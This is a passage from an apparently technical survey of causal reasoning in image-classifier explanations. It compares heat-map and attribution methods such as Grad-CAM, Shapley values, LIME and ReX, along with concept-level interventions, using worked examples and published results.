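The direction of causation also affects whether unlabelled pictures are useful. If the input causes the output, then, under the assumption about mechanisms, more inputs give no information about how one produces the other. If the output causes the input, more inputs can help. Tricycles produce pictures that resemble each other, so a program could group those pictures before anyone had labelled them. Schölkopf and colleagues predicted that semi-supervised learning, which trains on both labelled and unlabelled examples,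 would help only with problems where the input does not cause the output. They ran no new experiments but found support for the prediction in results from three other studies.

Photographs with written labels do not fit either case exactly. Extra unlabelled photographs could help a program predict an annotator's labels, because the objects in the photographs cause the pictures to form clusters, and the annotator is trying to name those objects. The rule for two variables would suggest that unlabelled photographs are useless, since the pixels come before the label, but that rule does not carry over directly to a chain of four variables.

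### Two opposite uses of "causal"

In research on making classifiers robust, "causal" often means nearly the reverse of what Lopez-Paz and colleagues mean by it. The first version of *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), titled *Causal ImageNet*, defined a class's causal attributes as visual features that are always part of the object, and its spurious attributes as features that are likely to appear with the object but are not part of it. By that definition, a tricycle's wheels are causal and the pavement is spurious.

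Singla and Feizi applied the definition by asking people. They took an image network trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to the pixels, and for each of 232 ImageNet classes they picked the five features that contributed most to the network's score. For each feature, five online workers saw the five images that activated it most strongly, with heat maps and altered versions that exaggerated the feature, and said whether it belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. A majority of the workers classed 1,000 of the 1,160 features as part of the main object and 160 as spurious. These answers show what people regard as part of an object, but the workers did not have to judge whether one thing caused another.

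| In the photograph | Would the tricycle be missing without it? | Would it be missing without the tricycle? | In Lopez-Paz and colleagues' sense | In Singla and Feizi's first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | Probably | No | Causal | Spurious |
| Child | Often | Sometimes | Causal, on the invented counts | Spurious |
| Shadow | No | Yes | Anticausal | Spurious |
| Wheels | Depends on the meaning of "tricycle" | Yes | Anticausal | Causal |

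*Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) uses the word in a similar way to Singla and Feizi. According to the paper, a model that has learned "the right cause" should attend to the region of the correct object. In one of its examples, existing classifiers attend to the floor and the viewpoint in a photograph of sunglasses, and label it "toilet tissue" or "sandal". The paper's own model attends to the sunglasses and labels the photograph correctly, which the paper credits to "the right causal features".

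The term "causal features" can be defended by looking at how a photograph gets its label. An annotator writes "tricycle" because she sees wheels, pedals and a saddle, and she would have written something else if someone had painted them out. The parts of an object are therefore causes of the label, although Lopez-Paz and colleagues count them as effects of the object's presence. Both claims can be true of the same photograph, but a reader who confuses them may wrongly conclude that a classifier with "causal features" has learned what brings tricycles onto pavements.

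A feature that is causal in Lopez-Paz and colleagues' sense can be a poor guide to what the object is. Singla and Feizi give fingers as an example of a spurious feature for the class "band aid". Yet a band aid is often in the picture because somebody cut a finger, and it would not be there without the finger. They also tested a standard network that correctly labelled 95.4% of the pictures of drakes, which are male ducks. Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5%, while adding noise to any region on the bird lowered it by at most 4.6%. Water is arguably one of the causes of a duck's presence, but a classifier that depends on it would probably miss a drake on a lawn.

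A similar reversal occurs with parts and wholes. For the class "space bar", the workers judged all five of the most important features spurious, presumably because those features showed the rest of the keyboard. But if cars cause the presence of wheels, by the same reasoning keyboards cause the presence of space bars, and the surrounding keys are evidence of a cause.

In the later version of their paper, Singla and Feizi replaced "causal" with "core", which avoids the problem. From here on, a core feature is a property of the object itself that people accept as grounds for the label, such as a tricycle's wheels. "Causal feature" and "anticausal feature" keep the meanings Lopez-Paz and colleagues give them and refer only to what causes what in the scene. Wheels are therefore both core and anticausal, although a part is not an effect in the ordinary sense. Pavement is causal but not core, and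 a shadow is neither causal nor core.

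## Does a heat map show what the classifier's answer depends on?

Ribeiro and colleagues could check that LIME was right about the snow because they had built the classifier to depend on it. Users of an ordinary classifier can't make this check, so they need the attribution to be faithful, meaning that it correctly shows what the model's answer depends on. The methods behind most heat maps define this dependence in different ways, and some mark regions that cannot affect the answer. Even a faithful map can mark something that neither causes the label nor helps predict it on its own.

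### Four ways to score a pixel

Write f(x) for the classifier's score for one label on an image x, and xᵢ for the value of pixel i. The simplest attribution is the gradient:

Gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient for pixel i is the rate at which the score would rise if that pixel became very slightly brighter and every other pixel stayed the same. In Johnson's four-pixel classifier, the gradients are the weights: 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. The fourth pixel has the largest gradient, although it added only 4.0 to the score while the second pixel took away 115.5.

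A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Suppose the score for "wolf" rises from 0 to 1 as snow covers the first half of the ground, and then stays at 1. When snow covers all the ground, removing a little doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0, even though removing all the snow would bring the score down to 0.

Occlusion makes a large change instead. It covers a region R with some filling, such as grey, leaves the rest of the picture alone and records how far the score drops:

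O(R) = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

Covering one feature at a time works badly when either of two features is enough to produce the classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier gives "tricycle" a score of 1 if it detects at least one of two wheels, and 0 otherwise. Covering either wheel leaves the score at 1, so each wheel gets an attribution of 0, although covering both would lower the score to 0.

The Shapley value deals with this by trying every combination of features:

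φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Each wheel now gets 0.5, because whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. The values always add up to the full score minus the score when no features are known. The drawback is that the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so software groups the pixels or samples the combinations.

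These methods sometimes agree. The invented photograph that illustrated LIME had three patches and a score of 0.92 for "wolf". Here are the methods' results for it when each fills removed patches with grey.

| | Animal | Snow | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Shapley value | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| LIME | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

The numbers are close because the effect of each patch hardly depends on which others are visible.

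Class activation maps work inside the network. The later layers of a convolutional network produce a stack of small grids, and each grid records how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM, a popular version, scores a position p as

L(p) = max(0, Σ αᵥ Bᵥ(p))

where Bᵥ(p) is the value of grid v at that position. The weight αᵥ is the gradient of the label's score with respect to grid v, averaged over all positions. Grad-CAM therefore treats a pattern as equally important wherever it appears, which may be false. Take a single grid with two cells, top and bottom, both with the value 1, and suppose the score is twice the top cell and ignores the bottom one. The gradients are 2 and 0, their average is 1, and both cells get an attribution of 1.

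In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau showed that this happens in a realistic network. They trained a network on ImageNet with some of its connections permanently set to zero, so that the bottom 54 of a picture's 224 rows could not affect the answer. The correct label was still among its top five for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% when no connections were zeroed. They then gave it pictures containing two objects of the same class, one of them in the bottom strip. For each heat map, they took the square root of the summed squared scores in the strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole picture, so a faithful map would get 0.

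On pictures made by combining two photographs, Grad-CAM averaged 22.7%, and six related methods averaged between 19.9% and 51.7%. A uniform map would score 49%, because the strip covers 24% of the picture and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. So Grad-CAM did give more weight to the part that the network could use, but the worst method, EigenCAM, did no better than a uniform map. HiResCAM, which weights each cell by its own gradient instead of an average, scored 0.0%. The error therefore seems to come from the averaging, rather than from class activation maps in general. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, Grad-CAM helped people more than any other method to predict the snow-dependent classifier's answers, so a map can help people spot a large, obvious cue and still be wrong about particular regions.

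### What to do about correlated features

To calculate v(S), a Shapley method has to fill in the features not in S. It can take them from pictures that match the features in S, which keeps the correlation between features, or from all the pictures, which breaks it. In the earlier example, using only matching pictures gave credit to snow, which the classifier never used. Janzing and colleagues recommend using all the pictures.

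Breaking the correlation has a cost, which *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates with a scatter plot of two correlated features. Many of the combinations that the method feeds to the model lie well outside the data it was trained on, where its behaviour may be arbitrary. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal and average 0. One model computes x₁ and another computes 3x₁ − 2x₂. They give the same answer for every input that ever occurs. For the input (1, 1), the Shapley values are:

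| | Breaking the correlation | Keeping the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Model x₁ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Model 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 3 and −2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Breaking the correlation correctly distinguishes the two models, but only by using inputs that neither will receive in practice. With photographs, such an input might show a wolf's legs under a piece of sofa. Keeping the correlation gives x₂ half the credit in the first model, even though that model does not use x₂.

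*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that whether Shapley values should keep or break the correlations between features depends on the purpose, and tests this in two settings. In the first, applicants want to know why a model made a prediction about them. Shapley values that broke the correlations were a better guide to changing the prediction. In the second, scientists want to find the features that matter in a set of biological data. A lasso model tends to pick one of several correlated features and drop the others, and here keeping the correlations recovered more of the true features. Breaking them worked better with a model that spread its weights over correlated features than with lasso.

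Breaking the correlation is the better choice for finding the causes of the model's answer, even though it produces strange inputs. Keeping the correlation can show which features occur together in the data, but not why. In a collection of sunny tricycle photographs, keeping it could make the shadow appear important even if the classifier's answer depended entirely on the wheels.

### A wall that helps to recognise wolves

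Suppose wolves are paler than huskies, and someone photographs both in front of the same grey wall, in either bright or dim light. Let y be 1 for a wolf and −1 for a husky, and let n be 1 for bright light and −1 for dim. The animal's brightness in the picture depends on both its fur and the light, so let it be x₁ = y + n. The wall's brightness is x₂ = n. All four combinations of animal and light are equally common.

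| Photograph | Animal, x₁ | Wall, x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, bright light | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wolf, dim light | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Husky, bright light | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Husky, dim light | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Half the pictures with a bright wall show wolves, as do half the pictures with a dark wall, so the wall alone does not predict the species. Painting the wall would not change the species either. But the best model, x₁ − x₂, uses both brightnesses and is always right. A model that used only the animal's brightness would have to guess in the two middle rows, so it would be right 75% of the time.

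For the wolf in dim light, the attributions are as follows, with the average value of 0 as the filling for occlusion.

| Method | Animal | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, breaking the correlation | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, keeping the correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every method attributes some of the classifier's answer to the wall, and two attribute all of it. The wall does affect the model's answer, because changing the wall's brightness changes that answer. The wall matters because it shows how much of the animal's brightness comes from the light.

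Statisticians call a variable like this a suppressor. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) defines it in causal terms as a feature that is unrelated to the label but affects another feature that the label also affects. In the example, the light is the suppressor, and the wall reveals the light. A user who saw the wall marked might think the classifier had learned a spurious correlation, like the one with snow. Removing the wall to correct this would reduce the accuracy from 100% to 75%. Clark and colleagues likewise warn against "correcting" a model that uses a watermark only to subtract it from the picture.

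Researchers disagree about whether a good attribution should mark suppressors because they disagree about what attributions are for. One proposal that Clark and colleagues draw on counts a feature as important only if it is statistically linked to the label. The wall should then get 0, which would be a mistake if the attribution is meant to be faithful to the classifier. A user can get both kinds of information by using a faithful attribution and also checking whether the marked feature predicts the label by itself. Snow would pass this check, but the wall would not. The check cannot show whether a feature that passes causes the label, is caused by it, or is linked to it by a confounder.

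### Random networks and planted watermarks

An edge detector's outline of a dog explains nothing about a classifier, because it would be the same for any classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, turned this point into a test. The researchers drew a heat map for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers and drew the map again. A heat-map method failed if the two maps looked alike. In another version, they compared the trained network's map with the map for a network trained on shuffled labels. The plain gradient passed the random-weights test, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient and produces cleaner-looking maps, failed.

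In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the choice of pictures may have caused this result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing to mark except the digit, so a sound method might mark it whether the network is trained or random. In their causal graph, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which pictures the test uses.

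To correct for this, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which only part of the picture mattered. In one, each picture paired photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the object from the first group. The trained network was about 77% accurate. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps rather than a numerical measure, but these are enough to show that a method can fail the test on standard pictures even though its maps depend on the network. Their result also makes the test less useful, because both methods now pass and it gives no reason to prefer either.

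Other tests change the picture instead of the network. A deletion test removes pixels in order of their attribution, highest first, and if the map is good, the classifier's score should fall quickly. An insertion test adds the pixels to a blank picture in the same order, and the score should rise quickly. The two tests can rank methods in opposite orders. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues ran both on ResNet50, a standard image network, with ImageNet pictures (*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, 2026). Grad-CAM did better on insertion than GradientSHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values, but worse on deletion. It scored 1.01 against 0.65 on insertion, where higher is better, and 0.41 against 0.10 on deletion, where lower is better.

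Chockler and colleagues do not consider deletion a reliable measure. One of their starfish photographs has four separate regions that are each enough for the label, so the score stays high until most of them are deleted, however good the map is. Clark and colleagues object that methods score better on tests of this kind for marking suppressors, as in the wall example, where deleting the wall makes the model worse.

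To test whether heat maps reflect what a network has learned, Clark and colleagues made three training sets from 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on the first set used the watermark. They ranked a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture with probability 0.92 on similar data, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The researchers then applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark, and compared the average attribution in the watermarked area with the average over the whole picture.

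The ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, for all three kinds of network. Whether the test picture had the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network was trained on the first set or the second explained only 2% to 3%. The ratios were highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training, and a simple edge detector, which uses no network, gave similar results.

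The maps may still have been faithful. A faithful map should mark anything that disturbs the answer, and an unfamiliar watermark could disturb a network that has never seen one. The third group of networks did do slightly worse on the half-watermarked test set (0.87, compared with 0.90 on clean pictures). But the experiment undermines the common practice of treating a highlighted feature as evidence that the network has learned to use it. Researchers did this in 2019, when a heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. Given Clark and colleagues' results, the map might have looked much the same if the network had not learned to use the watermark.

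A follow-up experiment is harder to reconcile with faithfulness. Clark and colleagues reversed the coding of brightness, so that 0 meant white instead of black, and repeated the procedure. The networks performed about as well as before, but for two of the five methods, adding the watermark now lowered the attribution in its area. A third method showed the same reversal in two of the three settings. This is probably because these methods multiply a pixel's influence by its distance from a comparison picture, typically one in which every value is 0. A white pixel coded as 0 then gets an attribution of 0, even if the network relies on it heavily.

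In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) consider such results part of a wider problem. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found parts of the brain that seemed to respond. Méloux and colleagues collect cases in which methods for interpreting neural networks gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In their own experiment, which used text rather than images, they fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights and found internal values that correlated with whether the review was positive.

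Méloux and colleagues first propose running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network too, and accepting only findings that stand out from that comparison. They call this "a very low bar". The comparison only guards against wrongly concluding that the marked region reflects something learned in training. It doesn't test whether the heat map is faithful, because a random network still computes its output from the picture, and a heat map could correctly show what that output depends on. They see a deeper problem in the fact that several incompatible explanations often fit the same behaviour equally well, so researchers choose between them using assumptions they rarely check.

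### The smallest set of pixels that keeps the answer

Some researchers start from a definition of cause instead of a formula for scoring pixels. The theory of actual causality, developed by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, concerns what caused one particular event, such as a single answer from a classifier. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a version with three conditions. A group of variables X, with the values they actually have, is a cause of an outcome if:

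1. X has those values and the outcome occurs;
2. the outcome would not have occurred if X had had some other values, perhaps with certain other variables held at their actual values;
3. no smaller part of X meets the second condition.

The second condition deals with backup causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Without her throw, the bottle would still have broken, because Billy's rock would have hit it. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

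Chockler and colleagues apply the theory in a tool called ReX. Its causal model of a classifier has only two layers. The first contains a variable for each pixel, which is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked. The second contains a single variable, O, which is 1 if the classifier gives the masked picture the same label as the original. An explanation is a set of pixels with two properties:

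- when those pixels are visible and all others are masked, O = 1;
- no smaller subset of those pixels has the same effect.

Occlusion finds the parts of an image whose removal changes the classifier's answer, whereas ReX looks for pixels that are enough by themselves to produce that answer. For the classifier that needs only one of two wheels, occlusion gives each wheel a score of 0, but each wheel (or some part of it) is an explanation in ReX's sense.

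Finding an exact explanation would take far too long for a real image, so ReX approximates one. It divides the picture into four random rectangles and runs the classifier on their combinations. A rectangle that is enough by itself to produce the original label gets a responsibility of 1, and two that are only enough together get 0.5 each. ReX keeps dividing the responsible rectangles until the pieces have fewer than ten pixels. It repeats this from 20 random starting divisions, averages the results and ranks the pixels. It then adds pixels to a masked picture in that order until the classifier gives the original label again. In a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person, the rear tyre was enough for the label "bus".

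Chockler and colleagues compared the size of these explanations with the size of those from other methods. For each method, they added pixels back in the order the method ranked them. The table shows the average share of an ImageNet picture needed to recover the label. ResNet50 and ConvNext are convolutional networks, and ViT is a transformer.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNext | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
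| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 43.6% | 54.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 3% to 5% therefore holds for the two convolutional networks but not for ViT. The comparison favours ReX because it is the only method tested that aims for the smallest sufficient set. ReX also did well on pictures to which the researchers had added black patches that did not change the label. With ResNet50, 97% of the pixels in its explanations lay outside the patches, compared with 85% to 92% for the other methods.

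ResNet50's answer can still depend on the other 97% of the picture. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, describe a photograph that ResNet50 labelled "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. ReX found a small set of pixels that kept the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04, which was still higher than for any other label. In a photograph of a ladybug, adding a few more pixels from the original picture to a sufficient set changed the answer to a young newt.

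Kelly and Chockler therefore define a stricter kind of explanation. Its pixels must be enough to produce the label, masking them must change the label, and they must give the same confidence as the full picture. Across three networks, ReX needed about 4% of the picture on average to keep the label, but about 53% to meet the stricter definition. LIME's ranking needed about 54% to meet it. The share of a picture that the answer "depends on" can thus vary more than tenfold with the definition, even for the same tool and networks.

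### Pixels that do not depend on each other

In ReX's causal model, no pixel depends on any other. Chockler and colleagues argue that this is accurate for images, because masking one pixel in a file leaves the others unchanged. They acknowledge that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but attribute the correlation to the world that produced the picture. Chockler and Halpern, however, write that there may well be causal connections between pixels, and that good explanations will need to deal with them, which no current approach seems to do.

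The first view is right about the image file. Painting a tricycle out of a photo leaves its shadow on the pavement, whereas moving the real tricycle moves the shadow too. If ReX returns part of a wheel and a strip of shadow as its explanation of "tricycle", those pixels together are enough for the classifier to give that label. ReX cannot identify the tricycle as the cause of the shadow, because its causal model has variables only for pixels and the label.

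*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) shows what changes when the inputs depend on each other. It uses tables of yes-or-no facts rather than images. In its example, a network predicts whether a loan applicant will default, using five facts: high income, high expenses, negative cash flow, unsecured exposure and a guarantor. A structural causal model specifies how these are related, for instance that high expenses without a high income tend to cause negative cash flow. One applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cash flow, no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The network gives a risk of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or above as high.

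Lowering this applicant's expenses reduces the risk to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause of the answer. Negative cash flow is also a cause, but less directly. In the causal model, making the cash flow positive also changes the applicant's unsecured exposure, and the answer remains "high risk". The answer changes only if we hold the exposure at its actual value, which the second condition in the definition of a cause allows. A method that treated the five facts as independent would not account for the change in exposure.

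Strobel and colleagues trained a network on records from SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, to flag households whose benefits might contain an error. They built a causal model from the programme's regulations. Treating the inputs as independent raised the median number of reported causes per household from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the causal model. In tests on artificial data, assuming independence recovered only a third of the true minimal causes.

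Their program handles far fewer variables than a photograph has pixels. When it searched for causes of every size, it finished every test with up to 28 variables within three minutes, but none with 34. When the researchers limited the search to causes of at most eight variables, it finished almost every test with up to 38 variables and some with 56. The program also assumes that the causal model it is given is correct. Regulations can supply that model for food assistance, but for a photograph someone would first have to decide which pixels belong to the tricycle, the pavement and the shadow, and then know how these depend on each other in the street.

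## What do we learn by changing one property of a picture and watching the answer?

A heat map can mark a fox's ear without showing whether the ear's shape, size or colour matters to the classifier. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) found this problem when they applied LIME and Shapley values to a bird classifier in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*. The maps highlighted the bird but could not separate, for instance, the shape of a wing from its pattern. One remedy is to change a property that people can name, keep the rest of the picture the same and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

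Users of Google's image-labelling service informally tested the effect of changing skin colour. Sani and colleagues describe a photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a digital thermometer, which the service labelled "gun". When someone crudely recoloured the skin light beige, the service labelled the same object "monocular". Google apologised and revised the program, but denied having evidence of systemic bias related to skin colour. One rough edit of one picture cannot show whether such bias exists. Testing for it properly requires many pictures, each edited to change only skin colour.

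### Switching a concept on and off

Goyal and colleagues define such a measurement, the causal concept effect. Write C for a concept, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and f(I) for the classifier's score for one label on an image I. The effect of C is

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where E is the average over images. Without the "do", the formula would compare pictures that happen to contain the concept with pictures that happen not to. Take the 200 invented photographs of wolves and huskies, and the classifier that gives every wolf a 1 and every husky a 0 whatever the ground. It averages 0.74 on the pictures with snow and 0.26 on the others, a difference of 0.48. But painting snow into every picture, or out of every picture, leaves its average at 0.50, so the causal concept effect of snow is 0.

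Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the same gap with real networks. Each picture contained one red or green bar, and the network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The researchers switched the colour in each test picture without changing the bar's position or width. The network's answers stayed the same, so the effect of colour was 0. Yet TCAV, the concept-based method that had helped people reject flawed classifiers of dog breeds, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

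The contrast is a little unfair to TCAV, whose score is the share of a class's pictures for which a small push towards the concept, inside the network, would raise the class's score. It counts directions rather than sizes, so a tiny effect could also produce 1.0. The plain difference in averages has no such excuse, and it was wrong as well:

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Difference in averages, no intervention | TCAV |
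|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A network that ignored colour and was always right would still show a difference in averages of about 0.20 in the first row, because more of the red bars were horizontal. In the lower rows, where 98% or 99% of the horizontal bars were red, the networks did use colour, though less than the difference in averages would suggest.

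Whether a network uses an added object also depends on how hard the task is. In another experiment, the researchers pasted a cut-out object, such as a dog, into photographs of rooms. Networks ignored the object when the classes were easy to tell apart, so the researchers chose bathrooms and showers, the two classes that were easiest to confuse. With the object in 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers, its effect was 0.69.

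The experimenter controls how pictures of bars and pasted objects are made, but can't remove the blonde hair from an ordinary photograph as cleanly. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a conditional variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. One compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the other rebuilds it from those numbers, a class label and a concept label. The first of their two methods uses the autoencoder to generate pairs of new pictures from the same random numbers, with the concept present in one picture and absent in the other. Its estimates were close to the true values. It gave 0.59 for the most biased bars, where the true value was 0.58, and 0.65 for the bathrooms, where the true value was 0.69.

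The other method rebuilds a given picture with the concept flipped, which is what someone would need to explain a particular answer. Its estimates in the same two cases were 0.30 and 0.35, about half the true effect. It can still produce a telling example, as it did for a network trained to tell women from men on pictures in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. The network gave one face with glasses a 0.88 probability of being a woman, and 0.40 after the autoencoder removed the glasses.

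A generator trained on confounded pictures may reproduce the confounding, for instance by drawing a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that the estimated effect of the class itself is large and that the estimated effect of a meaningless, randomly assigned label is near zero (it was 0.003 in their test on coloured digits). They warn that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong.

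### Turning a property up gradually

More recent image editors follow written instructions, and the user can set how strongly. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, use this to study one photograph at a time:

1. the user picks a property and writes an instruction, for example to darken an animal's fur;
2. the editor produces a series of versions that follow the instruction more and more closely;
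3. the classifier scores every version;
4. a program averages the size of the change in the score from step to step.

The editor is a diffusion model, which builds a picture by repeatedly estimating the noise in it and removing some. At each step it makes one estimate with the instruction, e(z, c), and one without, e(z, ∅), and combines them as

e(z, ∅) + s · [e(z, c) − e(z, ∅)]

Raising s exaggerates whatever the instruction contributes. Penzel and Denzler raised it from 1 to 15 in their fur experiment. If Iₓ is the version of the picture in which the property has the value x, and there are n versions, the score for the property is

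(1/n) Σ |∂f(Iₓ)/∂x|

A score of 0.01 means that the classifier's output moves by about one percentage point per step. The score uses absolute changes because an effect can reverse between steps. For example, an age classifier might raise its estimate as a young person's brown hair turns grey, then lower it as the hair turns white, since some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown with white would show no effect. To separate a systematic response from noise, the researchers also compare the score with 10,000 scores computed after randomly reordering the outputs.

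The researchers tested the method on three networks that tell cats from dogs. One learned from ordinary photographs, one only from dark cats and light dogs, and one only from light cats and dark dogs. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), reports that the network trained on dark cats and light dogs got 93.9% of similar pictures right, but only 45.8% when the colours were reversed. The researchers then darkened a light dog's fur in one photograph and, separately, the background. They also repeated the fur edit on all the test pictures.

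| Training pictures | Fur score, one dog | Did the answer flip? | Background score, same dog | Mean fur score, all dark-furred test cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | 0.0015 |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | 0.0047 |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | 0.0031 |

For the single dog, the score differs little between the ordinary network and the biased ones, although only the biased networks' answers changed. The average scores over many cats do separate them. All six scores for the single dog were statistically significant, including one of just 0.00006, so a significant score can be too small to matter.

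Penzel and Denzler also tested how well different methods could predict whether an edit to the fur would flip the classifier's answer. For the two biased networks, their score was right 84.3% and 82.2% of the time. For six attribution methods, including LIME and Grad-CAM, predictions based on how much the heat map changed under the edit were right between 56.5% and 67.7% of the time. This result is weaker than it looks, because the score is computed from the classifier's outputs along the same edit, and those outputs already show whether the answer flipped. The comparison does show that a change in a heat map is a poor predictor of a change in the answer.

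Pictures can also be edited without a generator. In photographs of skin, colourful patches often appear next to harmless moles, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign of health. Penzel and Denzler gradually blended such patches into ten pictures of melanoma. The score was 0.00531 for a ResNet18 network trained on pictures in which half the moles had patches, and 0.00061 for one trained without patches. By the end of the blending, the network trained with patches classified the melanomas as harmless on average. Three other architectures showed the same pattern.

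In a last experiment, the researchers photographed toy animals as they turned on a turntable and gave the pictures to CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a written description. The match with the correct name was best when the animal stood sideways and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera. The researchers intervened on the scene itself, so lighting and shadows changed as they would for any real object, which editing a photograph does not guarantee.

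### What should an edit leave alone?

It can be hard to produce a picture that differs in only one respect. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports how many generated pictures passed inspection as usable when the aim was to break one expectation about a scene: 120 of 135 for changes of colour, 80 of 158 for the direction an object faces, and 110 of 302 for the number of things in the picture.

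An edit can also leave traces unrelated to the property, and a classifier may respond to those. The same paper controls for this by having the image generator redraw the unedited photographs too, so that both sets carry whatever traces the generator leaves. A study that compares real photographs with generated edits lacks this control.

Even with a perfect image editor, we have to decide what else should change along with the property we edit. Suppose we remove a tricycle from a picture of a sunny pavement. If we leave its shadow, we learn how the tricycle's own pixels affect the classifier's answer. If we remove the shadow too, we learn what the classifier would have answered had the tricycle not been there. Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, argue for the second kind of edit, which intervenes on one factor, lets everything that depends on it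 change accordingly, and keeps everything else the same.

The two kinds of edit can give different numbers for the same classifier. For the classifier that recognises the animal perfectly, painting snow in and out of the pictures gave an effect of 0. In the invented world where snow itself attracts wolves, an edit that lets the real effects follow would sometimes replace a husky with a wolf, and the effect becomes 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. In the world where a cold climate brings both the snow and the wolves, the same procedure leaves the animals unchanged and gives 0. Photographs from the two worlds show the same counts, so a generator would need a causal model of the world, as well as the photographs, to make the right edit.

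Parafita and Vitrià assume somebody supplies the causal graph, and they train a small network for each variable to predict it from its direct causes. After an intervention, their program draws new values for everything downstream. They tested it on artificial pictures of coloured shapes in a room, with causal links they had invented. For example, changing an object's shape also changed its size. A classifier had misclassified one picture, and of all the factors they varied, only changing the floor's colour corrected the answer.

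The collection they used contains every combination of its factors, so they could look up each edited picture instead of generating it. For real photographs, they found no generator that met their requirements. One difficulty is that generators train on common examples. A generator told to add a moustache to a woman's face may fail, or may also make the face less feminine to fit the moustache. The result would then mix the effect of the moustache with the effects of the other changes.

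The isolated edit seems better for finding out what a classifier relies on, despite Parafita and Vitrià's argument. The 0.48 in the example reflects facts about wolves as much as the classifier, which never uses snow. Letting the effects follow is right for a different question, how the classifier's answers would change if something in the world changed. However, an isolated edit can produce scenes that were absent from the classifier's training data, such as a sunlit tricycle without a shadow, and its answers to those may not reflect how it treats normal scenes.

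### Searching for the smallest change

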